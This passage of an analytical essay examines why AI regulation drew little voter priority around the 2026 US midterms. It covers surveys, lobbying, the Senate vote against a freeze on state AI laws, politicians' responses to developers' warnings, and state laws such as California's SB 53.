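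The political scientist Pepper Culpepper described how public inattention helps companies in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He compared rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid little attention. Companies know their business better than officials do, and they can afford to lobby for years. Managers had much less control over the politics of executive pay, which angered voters. AI regulation looks well suited to quiet politics, because it is technical and the companies know far more about their models than anyone in government.

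Congressional staff did not expect AI to decide many votes. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staffers, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in November, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. At the start of the year, the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) found that 81% of voters in eight states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails on AI, and only 6% preferred no regulation. A senator whose staff had seen both surveys could conclude that opposing guardrails would displease most voters but lose the senator few votes.

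The AI industry can lose even when voters give the issue low priority, because its opponents can organise too. In July 2025, when few voters would have named AI as a top issue, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Large technology companies had wanted the freeze, but state attorneys general, governors of both parties and child-safety groups fought it.

Companies also have to consider that voters might start paying attention. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed their tactics before the election because of a backlash in both parties. The PACs evidently thought public hostility could hurt their candidates, even though voters ranked AI far below the cost of living as a priority.

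### How politicians answered the warnings

In the week after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump attacked the "doomers" online. Rothschild describes his approach to AI as "all-gas, no-brakes". In *Trump and AI*, 19% of likely voters approved of his AI policy and 52% disapproved, while 76% put safety ahead of innovation. But the same unpopularity would have hurt him more politically on an issue that decided votes.

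Others in Washington used the warnings to support their own proposals. Sanders promised a ban on superintelligence, and Sacks demanded that Anthropic pause its share sale. Rothschild writes that other Republicans held more nuanced views than Trump's, and that Democrats stressed the issue's urgency without agreeing on a plan. By October, Congress had at least two competing approaches, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's weaker draft.

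Politicians disagreed about what the developers' warnings justified, and no group of voters was large or insistent enough to settle the argument. Politicians might have ignored the warnings if they had thought nobody believed them.

Before the autumn, the states had gone further than Congress. California had enacted SB 53, and in December 2025 New York's governor signed a weakened version of the AI safety law that Alex Bores had sponsored. That same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. How much priority voters give AI therefore matters more, because a governor who expects to be sued over a law needs a reason to defend it.

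Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress that meets in January 2027, but Trump can veto what it passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. AI rules will therefore need his signature or many Republican votes. In the poll that Sanders and Catalini describe, about as many voters wanted Congress to give high priority to AI laws as to investigating the Trump administration. Congress can begin an investigation without the president's consent, so Democrats may well find that easier than passing AI laws.
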